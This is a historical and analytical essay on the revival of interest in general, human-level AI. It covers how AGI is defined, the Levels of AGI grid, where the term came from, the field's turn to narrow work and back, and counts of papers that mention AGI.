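# The revival of interest in general, human-level AI: indicators and interpretations

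## What separates narrow from general AI, and what would count as a revival?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do things people use their minds for, such as playing chess, translating a text or diagnosing an illness. Its founders, in the 1950s, hoped to build machines as broadly capable as people. For decades afterwards, most researchers worked on systems for single tasks. Since about 2000, and far more visibly since 2022, researchers, companies and governments have again declared broadly capable machines their aim. Whether this is a revival, and of what, depends on how one defines a few terms that writers often use loosely.

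Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of related tasks. A chess program is narrow even if it beats every human player. General AI can handle many different kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically built it for. The most common form today is the general-purpose model (also called a foundation model), a single model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Human-level AI matches people across most or all cognitive, as opposed to physical, tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across most cognitive tasks.

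Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has been the usual name since the 2000s for general AI at about human level. Definitions differ, and the term's meaning has drifted. One sample definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), for instance, requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill, which is closer to superintelligence.

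### Breadth and level

These terms combine breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, with level, how well it does them. To illustrate the difference, Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, compares a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, since no person can match its arithmetic and it does nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but weak. They could produce a summary, a poem or a line of French on request, but the results were often poor.

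A language model can be called general, even though its developers train it on a single task, because users can ask it an open-ended range of things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser quotes, argues that predicting the next word is a special case because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. A chess engine is also trained on one task, but it learns only how to play chess.

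Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig went further in a 2023 essay, arguing that the language models of that year were already AGI because the term refers to generality. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind. They argued that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough, despite its breadth. Their paper sets out a grid that records both breadth and performance.

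### The “Levels of AGI” grid

The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its columns are narrow and general. Narrow means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The placements are approximate, and "none yet" refers to when Morris and colleagues wrote.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
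| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | services that pass tasks to human workers, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | the voice assistants Siri and Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none yet |
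| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), StockFish (chess) | none yet; the name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues place the calculator at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI. It still illustrates narrowness, but AlphaFold and StockFish are better examples of superhuman narrow AI.

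A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a test had ten tasks, and "most" meant more than half. A system at or above the 50th percentile on seven tasks, and at or above the 90th on three of those seven, would be Competent but not Expert, because three tasks are too few. Morris and colleagues used this rule to rate the language models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" overall. They judged the models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

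A system can be high on performance and low on generality, or the reverse, but the two measurements are not quite independent. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target performance threshold, so we have to choose the threshold before we can measure generality, and a higher threshold gives a smaller range.

The grid also helps compare definitions. Morris and colleagues use "AGI" for the general column from Level 1 upwards, including systems well below human level. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition fits Emerging. The AI researcher Shane Legg earlier defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which fits Competent. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match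 to Exceptional. People using different definitions can therefore agree on what a system can do but disagree about whether AGI exists.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the grid and then propose their own levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the grid's columns treat generality as binary, and replaced them with five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The objection seems right, since AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, shares a cell with StockFish, which plays only chess. It also matters for measuring a revival, because systems could grow steadily broader for years without changing column.

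Another difficulty is whom to compare the machine with. Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the relevant skill; a test of English writing, for example, would compare the machine only with people literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For a specialised skill such as programming, the second standard could be far lower than the first.

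Burnell and colleagues also replace the single rating, giving a system a percentile in each of ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), problem solving, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning. They expect that a serious weakness in even one faculty would leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. That is stricter than a rule about "most tasks", under which a system could reach Competent despite such a weakness.

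The breadth of human abilities is a convenient yardstick for general AI, but it falls well short of complete generality. Pennachin and Goertzel (2007), in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract and much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

### Where the names come from

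“Strong AI” is the oldest of the rival names, and it originally meant something different. The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands. That claim is about consciousness and understanding, which a system might lack no matter how many tasks it could do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used the phrase to describe ability. *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005) uses “strong” AI to mean machine intelligence that covers the full range of human intelligence. Kurzweil's opposite term was “narrow AI”, which stayed in use longer than “strong AI”.

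The term “human-level AI” specifies a level of ability and only implies breadth. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel noticed several workshops on “human level intelligence” at mainstream AI conferences in the mid-2000s, but he disliked the term (Goertzel, 2007). He has since told Musser that the human level is “an arbitrary point” and that there is no reason to expect machines to stop there.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which is mainly about how molecular manufacturing would change the balance of military power but also considers the effect of AI. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in speed and complexity, reasons with general knowledge, and could replace people in almost any part of industrial or military work. Morris and colleagues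 fault this definition for emphasising brain-like processes alongside capabilities. But Gubrud goes on to say that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin around 2002. Its provisional title, “Real AI”, seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested “Artificial General Intelligence”. The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper, which none of them knew about and which Goertzel learned of some years later. “Strong AI” was unsuitable because Searle had already given it a meaning. Its natural opposite, “weak AI”, also seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built things like Deep Blue, the program that beat the world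 chess champion.

Other participants give slightly different accounts. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) credit Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss with jointly coining the term in 2002. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, credit Legg alone and date it to 2001. The accounts agree that the term was coined for the book and that Legg was involved.

The word “general” came from psychology. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, traces the concept to “general intelligence”, or the g factor, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel saw the similarity to the psychological term as an advantage but thought “general” was imperfect, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. In the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that not only solves complex problems in many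 domains but also controls itself and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Most later definitions leave out this inner life. Morris and colleagues explicitly exclude consciousness because there is no agreed way to detect it in a machine.

### Three things that could revive

A revival of interest in general AI can mean that people use the term more, that more people aim to build it, or that more work goes into general systems. Each of these can change without the others.

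Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers a year. In one year 10 of them mention AGI, and ten years later 100 do, because papers now customarily open with a sentence about the long-term future of AI. The papers still describe programs for reading X-rays or forecasting electricity demand. Use of the term has risen tenfold without any increase in work on general systems.

Suppose a software company replaces forty separate programs, for tasks such as translating, summarising and sorting complaints, with a single model it has trained to do all forty jobs. The model can also do others nobody planned for. The company calls it a customer service engine, wants only to cut costs, and never mentions AGI. Work on general systems has increased, but use of the term "AGI" and the stated aim of building it have not.

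Researchers can also sincerely want general AI while working on narrow problems, even spending a whole career on chess. Pennachin and Goertzel distinguished projects aimed explicitly at AGI from the much larger body of narrow work, where many researchers presumed that solving small problems in isolation would help solve the larger problem of general AI.

What counts as work on general systems is open to dispute. Voss and Jovanović count only work that is an identified step in a detailed plan for achieving AGI, so they exclude research on generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. They regard DeepMind and other large efforts as only "nominally" working on AGI. Their test depends on knowing which plan is right, and nobody does. A system's abilities are easier to observe. Building one model that translates, writes code and answers legal questions is work on a general system, whatever theory of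 intelligence its builders hold and whether or not it leads to human-level AI.

Each indicator of interest is better evidence for some of these three than for others. Counts of papers, news stories and web searches that contain "AGI" or a similar phrase measure use of the term. They need to be converted into shares of the total, because a field that doubles in size will produce twice as many mentions with no change in emphasis. Company missions, government strategies and surveys that ask researchers about their goals are evidence of the stated aim, but a mission statement may be written to attract investors or recruits, and a survey about when human-level AI will arrive records forecasts rather than goals. The best evidence of work on general systems is the range of tasks that new systems can do, together with the money, staff and computing power used to build them. Funding is hard to classify,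 because an investor in a company that says it is building AGI may be paying for a general-purpose model, a narrow product made from one, or the data centres that run both.

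## When did AI research turn away from general intelligence, and who brought it back?

AI research turned away from general intelligence gradually, between the late 1960s and the 1990s, though a few researchers never did. The return began in the mid-2000s, well before large language models made it visible. It came from some of the field's elders, a small group of researchers who had adopted the name AGI, and a handful of start-ups.

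### The founding aim

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested funding for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals that summer, and thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than slow computers.

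McCarthy and colleagues aimed for general intelligence, but their plan was a list of separate topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thinking. They did not say how the results would fit together. The field therefore divided intelligence into sub-problems from the start, a division some of its founders later deplored.

The best-known early attempt at a general program was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw began in 1957. A user described a problem as a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted moves. The program compared the current situation with the goal and looked for a move that would reduce the difference. If that move was not yet possible, the program set a new goal of making it possible. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent taking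 a child to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school, and a car can do that. The car will not start, so the next goal is a working battery. Only the description changed from one problem to the next. In practice the program solved logic exercises and puzzles, and a person had to write the description, which is often the hard part.

Early researchers expected quick success. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years. In *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, Brooks (2018) points out that this is only 3,000 years of work, which is small compared with many modern software projects. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would technically be able to replace people in every function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years", as the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of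 the ACM, 2023). In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

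### Why researchers turned to narrower problems

Programs like the General Problem Solver search through sequences of moves, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. If ten moves are available at every step, a twelve-step solution is one of a trillion candidates. Rules of thumb can reduce the number, but nobody found any that worked well for problems in general. In the 1970s computer scientists developed a theory of how difficult problems are for computers to solve. AI researchers who applied it found that many of their central problems in planning, learning and reasoning had no known fast method that works in every case.

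One response was to shrink the world the program had to deal with. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks in ordinary English. It could answer complicated questions about the blocks' relative sizes, work out what "it" referred to, and explain its own actions. There were so few objects and actions that Winograd could write separate code for each verb. Many researchers hoped that the techniques would extend to language in general, but the techniques did not. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the famous sample conversation and that the program was unreliable even in its world of blocks, as Haigh recounts in a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM).

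Another response was to give programs more knowledge. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of the field's first twenty years. This could have led to more general systems, since people know a little about almost everything, but most of the work went into specialized systems. It is much easier to write down what a specialist knows about blood infections than what everybody knows about the world.

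Funders were also asking for applied results. Haigh writes that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly provided over half of the world's spending on AI in the 1960s. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any promise of a product. But in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research that was not directly related to military needs. That year the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning report to Britain's Science Research Council, which had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from the country's main AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he opposed ambitious work to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence, which was the part closest to general AI.

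Many histories call the years after 1973 the first "AI winter", when funding and interest dried up. Haigh disputes this with membership figures for SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The funding cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose staff later wrote most of the histories. The membership figures do not show what the members were working on, but they do rule out the explanation that general AI declined in the 1970s because AI as a whole did.

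In the 1980s, specialized AI became an industry. An expert system combines if-then rules, taken from interviews with specialists, with a program that chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. Its builders ran it on test cases, traced each mistake to a faulty rule and asked the specialist for a better one. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led much of this work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. His group built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. The group also removed Mycin's medical rules and offered the remaining program, Emycin, as a shell for rules from other fields. Emycin's reasoning method was general, but people still had to collect new knowledge for each use.

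The most widely advertised success was XCON, which turned customers' orders for VAX computers into manufacturing plans. It started with 480 rules. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies found that they had to hire new experts for software meant to replace experts. Few could afford to, and the market collapsed. At the end of 1987 the Pentagon agency dropped its self-driving land vehicle, the showpiece of a large military AI programme it had started in 1983.

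This was the real AI winter, according to Haigh, and it lasted about two decades. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, had warned in 1984 that a collapse would send everyone rushing to rename their projects, and much of the work did continue under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. By 2010, references to artificial intelligence in Google's collection of English books were less than a third as common as at their peak. Narrow systems had caused the winter, but it made any ambition for AI harder to admit to, including general AI. It also had benefits. According to *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, AI became more pluralistic as loss of faith in the old approaches made room for new ones.

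Many of the new approaches succeeded by tackling problems on which progress could be scored. In speech recognition, for example, competing teams could run their programs on the same recordings and count the wrong words. A team that cut its errors from 10% to 8% could publish the result and show it to a sponsor. Nobody had a comparable score for general intelligence. Nils Nilsson had worked in AI for almost its entire history, including on Shakey, an early mobile robot. His 2006 talk, *Routes to the Summit*, compares the field to a mountaineering expedition. It describes the methods of this period as so useful that many climbers left the mountain for "green valleys", meaning problems in biology, business and defence. On his account, success as well as failure drew people away from general AI.

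By 1996, AI's founding aim had become one specialty among many. That year, Doyle and colleagues divided the field into ten areas, and only one of them, cognitive modelling, included building integrated systems that reproduce features of human thought.

### Deep Blue

Chess shows that a sub-problem can be solved without solving the larger problem it was meant to represent. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ games to 2½.

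Deep Blue used chips designed for chess to examine up to about 200 million positions a second, and it evaluated them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. None of this would help it play draughts. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, use Deep Blue as their classic example of narrow AI because it could not apply its skill elsewhere without substantial reprogramming by people. They make a similar point about Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had to answer questions on almost any subject, so its task looked much broader than chess, but moving it to insurance or call centres would have required new programming and people to score the relevant data.

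### Was general AI abandoned?

Several leading AI researchers thought the field had turned away from general intelligence. Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) describes a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which are highly competent in one specialised area. McCarthy complained in a 1996 lecture that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many researchers to redefine AI mistakenly. He argued that some of the new definitions left people to do parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself. Minsky told an audience in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s. Nilsson's history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), has a section called "Scaling Back AI's Goals".

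McCarthy and Minsky had a stake in the matter. They had spent decades on common-sense reasoning with symbols and rules, and by the time they complained, the field was moving towards statistics. A researcher who thought statistical learning was the better route to general intelligence would have seen progress in what Minsky considered brain death. But others without that stake made the same observation. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, wrote that nobody in AI claimed to be able to cover the range of abilities that Turing's conversational test implies. This is good evidence about the systems of the time, but not about their builders' hopes.

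Brooks, who led MIT's AI laboratory and became known for simple insect-like robots, rejects the idea that the field turned away from general intelligence. In his view, all AI researchers were ultimately interested in general human intelligence, however narrow their results looked. They worked on simulated blocks because cameras and robot arms were crude, and because they thought progress on blocks would later matter for human-level intelligence. The field then grew too large for anyone to follow all of it, and specialists set up their own conferences, where reviewers understood the history of their problems. Brooks belonged to two such groups, one on artificial life and one on simulating animal behaviour.

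"All" is surely too strong. The people Nilsson describes as turning to business problems were AI researchers too, and some people must have entered the field because they liked statistics or wanted to improve medical scans. But Brooks and Nilsson disagree less than they seem to, since both describe a field whose daily work had become narrow. They disagree about how many people still saw that work as a step towards general intelligence, and there is little evidence about that except the recollections of people who were there.

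Some researchers also had a respectable argument that narrow work was the right way to reach general AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that researchers working upwards from perception and movement would one day meet those working downwards from reasoning. He compared this to driving the golden spike that joined two halves of a railway. The philosopher Stevan Harnad objected in 1990 that the two approaches would not simply meet in the middle, because the symbols in a reasoning program have no meaning for it unless they are built up from perception. Nilsson offered another version of the argument in 1995, suggesting that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

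A few large projects pursued general AI directly. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell began Soar in the early 1980s, and in their main paper on it, in 1987, they called it "an architecture for general intelligence". Soar is a fixed set of mechanisms meant to work on any task. When it cannot choose its next action, it sets up that choice as a new problem, solves it by searching, and stores the answer as a rule so that it need not search again. To test Soar, the team used it to rebuild part of XCON's configuration task, one of many tasks that the same mechanisms could handle. Laird was still developing Soar when the revival began, and he helped organise the revival.

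Douglas Lenat started Cyc at an American industrial consortium in the early 1980s to write down common sense. He estimated that entering an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years, not far from Turing's estimate of 3,000. He expected the program would then know enough to learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports that Cyc had 400 researchers and more than $500 million, although these figures seem more likely to describe the whole consortium. Cyc never became able to teach itself, partly because it proved impossible to build a single consistent body of knowledge. The project moved to a private company in 1994 and grew to 30 million rules.

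Japan's Fifth Generation project (1982 to 1992) is a more doubtful case. Its planners spoke of computers that would hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. Most of the work went into parallel computers and logic programming for them. This might have served as a foundation for general AI, but it was not a general system. The project produced working machines but missed its larger goals. Its greatest effect on AI was probably abroad, where Feigenbaum and others used the fear of Japanese competition to win money for expert systems.

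"Abandonment" roughly describes most of the work, but not all researchers gave up the aim of general AI. Some did, others kept it as a distant hope while working on something else, and a small minority kept building systems they meant to be general.

### The return, from 2004 to 2012

In 1995 Nilsson predicted a revival of efforts to build programs with general, humanlike competence, and signs of it appeared about a decade later. In October 2004 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, held a symposium on achieving human-level intelligence through "integrated systems and research". Its premise was that the field had split into specialties and nobody was combining their results. A workshop on human-level AI followed at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2005, and in March 2006 AAAI held a symposium on what cognitive science could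 contribute to AI's hardest problems.

In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do. Researchers could then measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, as Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* recounts. As quoted by Adams and colleagues, Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that would start with few built-in abilities and could learn any of the jobs. He preferred this to building a separate program for each job. Both approaches could produce the same score, so the score alone would not show whether AI had become general.

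In July 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, Nilsson reported that the remaining researchers were returning to their original goal of human-level AI. He thought it might take them another fifty years or longer to reach it. As an example of difficult progress already made, he cited a Volkswagen that had driven itself 132 miles through the desert, an impressive but narrow result. Two years later, he lectured to Stanford students on *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008).

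Ben Goertzel and colleagues were meanwhile building a separate community around the name AGI. They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. The edited book for which they had chosen the name came out in 2007, about five years after work on it began. The first annual AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. The organisers had support from established institutions, as AAAI sponsored the conference in each of its first four years and Google hosted it in 2011.

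AGI researchers lacked a shared method. Some worked on mathematical theories of an ideal intelligence, others on systems modelled on human psychology, robots or logic. Adams and colleagues admit that there were nearly as many designs for AGI as researchers in the field. They considered the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results the greatest impediment to progress. Researchers in speech and computer vision already had such frameworks, in the form of shared tests.

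### What the 2012 roadmap proposed to measure

The roadmap was an attempt to supply one. Laird and the computer scientist Pat Langley had held two workshops on how to evaluate human-level AI, in late 2008 and early 2009. A third, at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, led to the article that twelve researchers, including Goertzel, published in AAAI's magazine in 2012. The roadmap took its basic requirements from work by Laird and his colleague Robert Wray. One was that a system should be able to take on new tasks without being reprogrammed, which Deep Blue could not do.

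A mathematical definition of general intelligence already existed, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). It scores a system π by the reward it can expect in every possible computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the system's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. The definition captures breadth, but no procedure can calculate K in general, so the definition cannot serve directly as a test. Adams and colleagues objected that people are much better at the kinds of environment in which human intelligence develops than at arbitrary ones. Nobody knew how to describe that class of environments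 formally, so even a perfect definition of general intelligence would not specify what counts as human-level.

They turned to child development instead. Their map has the stages of an individual child's thinking on one axis, from infancy to adult reasoning, and growing involvement with other people and culture on the other. It has seven milestones:

- learning to play many different video games, including new ones, from only the picture, sound and score
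- learning in a preschool, as a robot or as a character in a virtual world
- working through a primary school reading course and passing the usual tests
- understanding a story or scene and retelling it in another form, such as turning a cartoon into words
- taking part in a high school class as a virtual student
- making coffee in a stranger's house, a challenge that comes from a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple
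- passing Nilsson's employment test.

The tasks within a milestone would together have to cover 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, reasoning, planning, social interaction, emotion and the ability to create new things. Each task would have its own performance measure, numerical where possible. In one preschool task, Sam sees Ben put a ball in a red box and then leaves the room. Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is, which tests whether it can distinguish another person's beliefs from the facts.

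Adams and colleagues suggested a rough way to interpret the results. A system that did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several of the milestones, would represent interesting progress towards AGI. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the system's makers could reasonably say they were almost there. With 14 areas, these thresholds round up to four, seven and thirteen. The percentages have no theoretical basis, and Adams and colleagues did not present them as precise. The scheme also weights all areas equally, so counting and measuring with simple tools are worth as much as reasoning.

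They recognised a more serious weakness: someone could pass a long list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each and adding a switch to choose between them. To make this harder, though not impossible, they specified broad families of tasks in unfamiliar settings, such as any preschool instead of one known in advance, and included many tasks that require learning. They also refused to say in which order a system should acquire its abilities, because a researcher in deep learning might start with perception and one in logic with language. This kept the support of the different camps, but left the roadmap without guidance on what to do next.

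The article ends by inviting others to write the detailed tasks and measures, so it is unfinished as a measuring instrument, and it reports no scores for any system. It is better evidence that a community had stated a shared aim but was far from agreeing on how to reach it. Its approach of testing a list of human abilities has lasted, and Google DeepMind took a similar approach in 2026 with its ten cognitive faculties.

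### The first companies

Start-ups hired full-time staff to pursue general AI, which had mostly lacked them since the 1980s. On 24 March 2005, newspapers across the United States reported that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot pocket computer, had founded a company, Numenta, to achieve human-level AI by applying neuroscience. The computer scientist Peter Kassan, in a sceptical article on the failures of AI, attributed the wide coverage to Hawkins's fame. Dileep George, who had co-founded Numenta, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. Vicarious also aimed to build general AI by learning from the brain. Its first widely reported result, in 2013, was a program that could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots.

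Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis was a chess prodigy and game designer who had become a neuroscientist. Legg was a direct link to the AGI community. He had suggested the name "AGI" and written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Hutter. DeepMind's stated mission was to "solve intelligence", a goal that most academic researchers would then have hesitated to put in a grant application.

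DeepMind's first famous result came close to the roadmap's video-game milestone. In December 2013 it reported a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. The program did better than earlier methods on six of them and better than an expert human player on three. A 2015 version covered 49 games with the same learning method and settings, but DeepMind trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, and each copy could play only the game it was trained on. By the roadmap's standard this was a partial success, because the system didn't have to be reprogrammed for a new game but couldn't carry over what it had learned from another.

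GoodAI was much less successful. The Czech video-game developer Marek Rosa started it in Prague in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. Brooks discusses an unnamed Eastern European company, evidently GoodAI, that promised AGI within ten years and planned to put everything into one universal algorithm that would learn from its environment and a teacher. Brooks observes that Turing had suggested the same thing in 1948 and, unlike the company, had a few ideas about how to do it.

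### How small was the revival?

Brooks counted the AGI community's publications in 2018 to show journalists that there was no large new push for general AI. Set beside other groups he describes, they look like this:

| Group | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* | 47 papers | 2009 to 2018 |
| AGI conference | about 20 papers a year | from 2008 |
| Artificial life conference | 56 papers, many hundreds of participants | 1994 |
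| *International Journal of Computer Vision* | 2,080 articles | 1987 to 2018 |

The AGI journal published about five papers a year and the computer vision journal about 67. The latter is one of half a dozen major journals in computer vision, which also has at least four major conferences a year. A 1994 conference on artificial life, a breakaway group that never entered the mainstream, had more than twice as many papers as a typical AGI conference. The NIPS conference accepted about 400 papers in 2015.

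Brooks found that many of the AGI papers consisted of theory, predictions and discussions of risk, and he found no system that displayed intelligence in a meaningful way. He also reviewed the output of a research institute near San Francisco, evidently the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studied how to make AGI safe. Of its 93 publications and talks since 2001, 36 were predictions of when AGI would arrive. Because the press often cited groups like these, they could make the pursuit of general AI look far larger than it was.

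Brooks was right about the size of this community but drew too strong a conclusion from it. In the same essay he wrote that AI was not at any sudden inflection point, and language models made that look wrong within about five years. His count left out most of the people who would matter most. DeepMind published its main results at machine learning conferences and in *Nature*, where nothing marked them as AGI research, and Laird's work on Soar had its own venues. The number of people involved in the AGI conference and journal is therefore only a minimum for how many shared the aim, and it was a poor predictor of where progress would come from.

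The revival was very small before 2015, even by a generous count. It consisted of a conference with about twenty papers a year, a few symposia, some long-running academic projects and several young companies. DeepMind, the most important of these companies, had well under a hundred employees when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

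## What do counts of papers, news mentions and searches show?

Brooks measured the AGI community by counting the papers from one journal and one conference. Other researchers have searched much larger collections of papers and company documents for particular words. Their counts show that people in law, medicine and education now write about AGI, as well as people in computer science, and that more companies have mentioned it to investors since the middle of 2025, though still very few. The counts are much weaker evidence of how many people are trying to build general AI. The longest series, which covers about fifty years of documents on AI, shows a shift towards specific systems up to 2017.

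### Choices behind a count

Anyone counting papers has to choose a database, the search terms, the parts of each paper to search, the years to cover, and a total to compare the count with (the denominator).

A database that covers every discipline needs a way to identify which papers are about AI. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2026) uses data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The data come from a collection of more than 260 million academic articles, and an automated system labels those related to AI. An article with authors in both the United States and Japan counts once for each country. This is a sensible way to compare countries, but adding their totals together counts some articles more than once.

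A narrower source is easier to define but may not have a category for general AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, using five subfields: artificial intelligence, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. A paper on a general-purpose language model could fall into the same subfield as one on a program that only translates, so growth in a subfield does not show whether work on general systems has grown.

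The number of papers found to mention AGI depends on which parts of each paper are searched. A full-text search finds every paper that names AGI, even if only in one sentence of the introduction about the distant future. A title search misses papers on AGI whose titles describe only a method. Searching titles and abstracts is a common compromise, since an abstract has little room for passing remarks.

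### Papers that name general AI

Raman, Iyer and Nedungadi (2025), in *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals*, made this compromise. On 15 January 2025 they searched Dimensions, a large database of research publications, for eleven terms in titles and abstracts:

- "artificial general intelligence", "artificial general intelligence system" (or "systems") and "artificial GI"
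- "strong AI" and "strong artificial intelligence"
- "human level AI", "human level artificial intelligence" and "human-like AI"
- "artificial superintelligence" (or "superintelligent"), "superintelligent systems" and "machine superintelligence".

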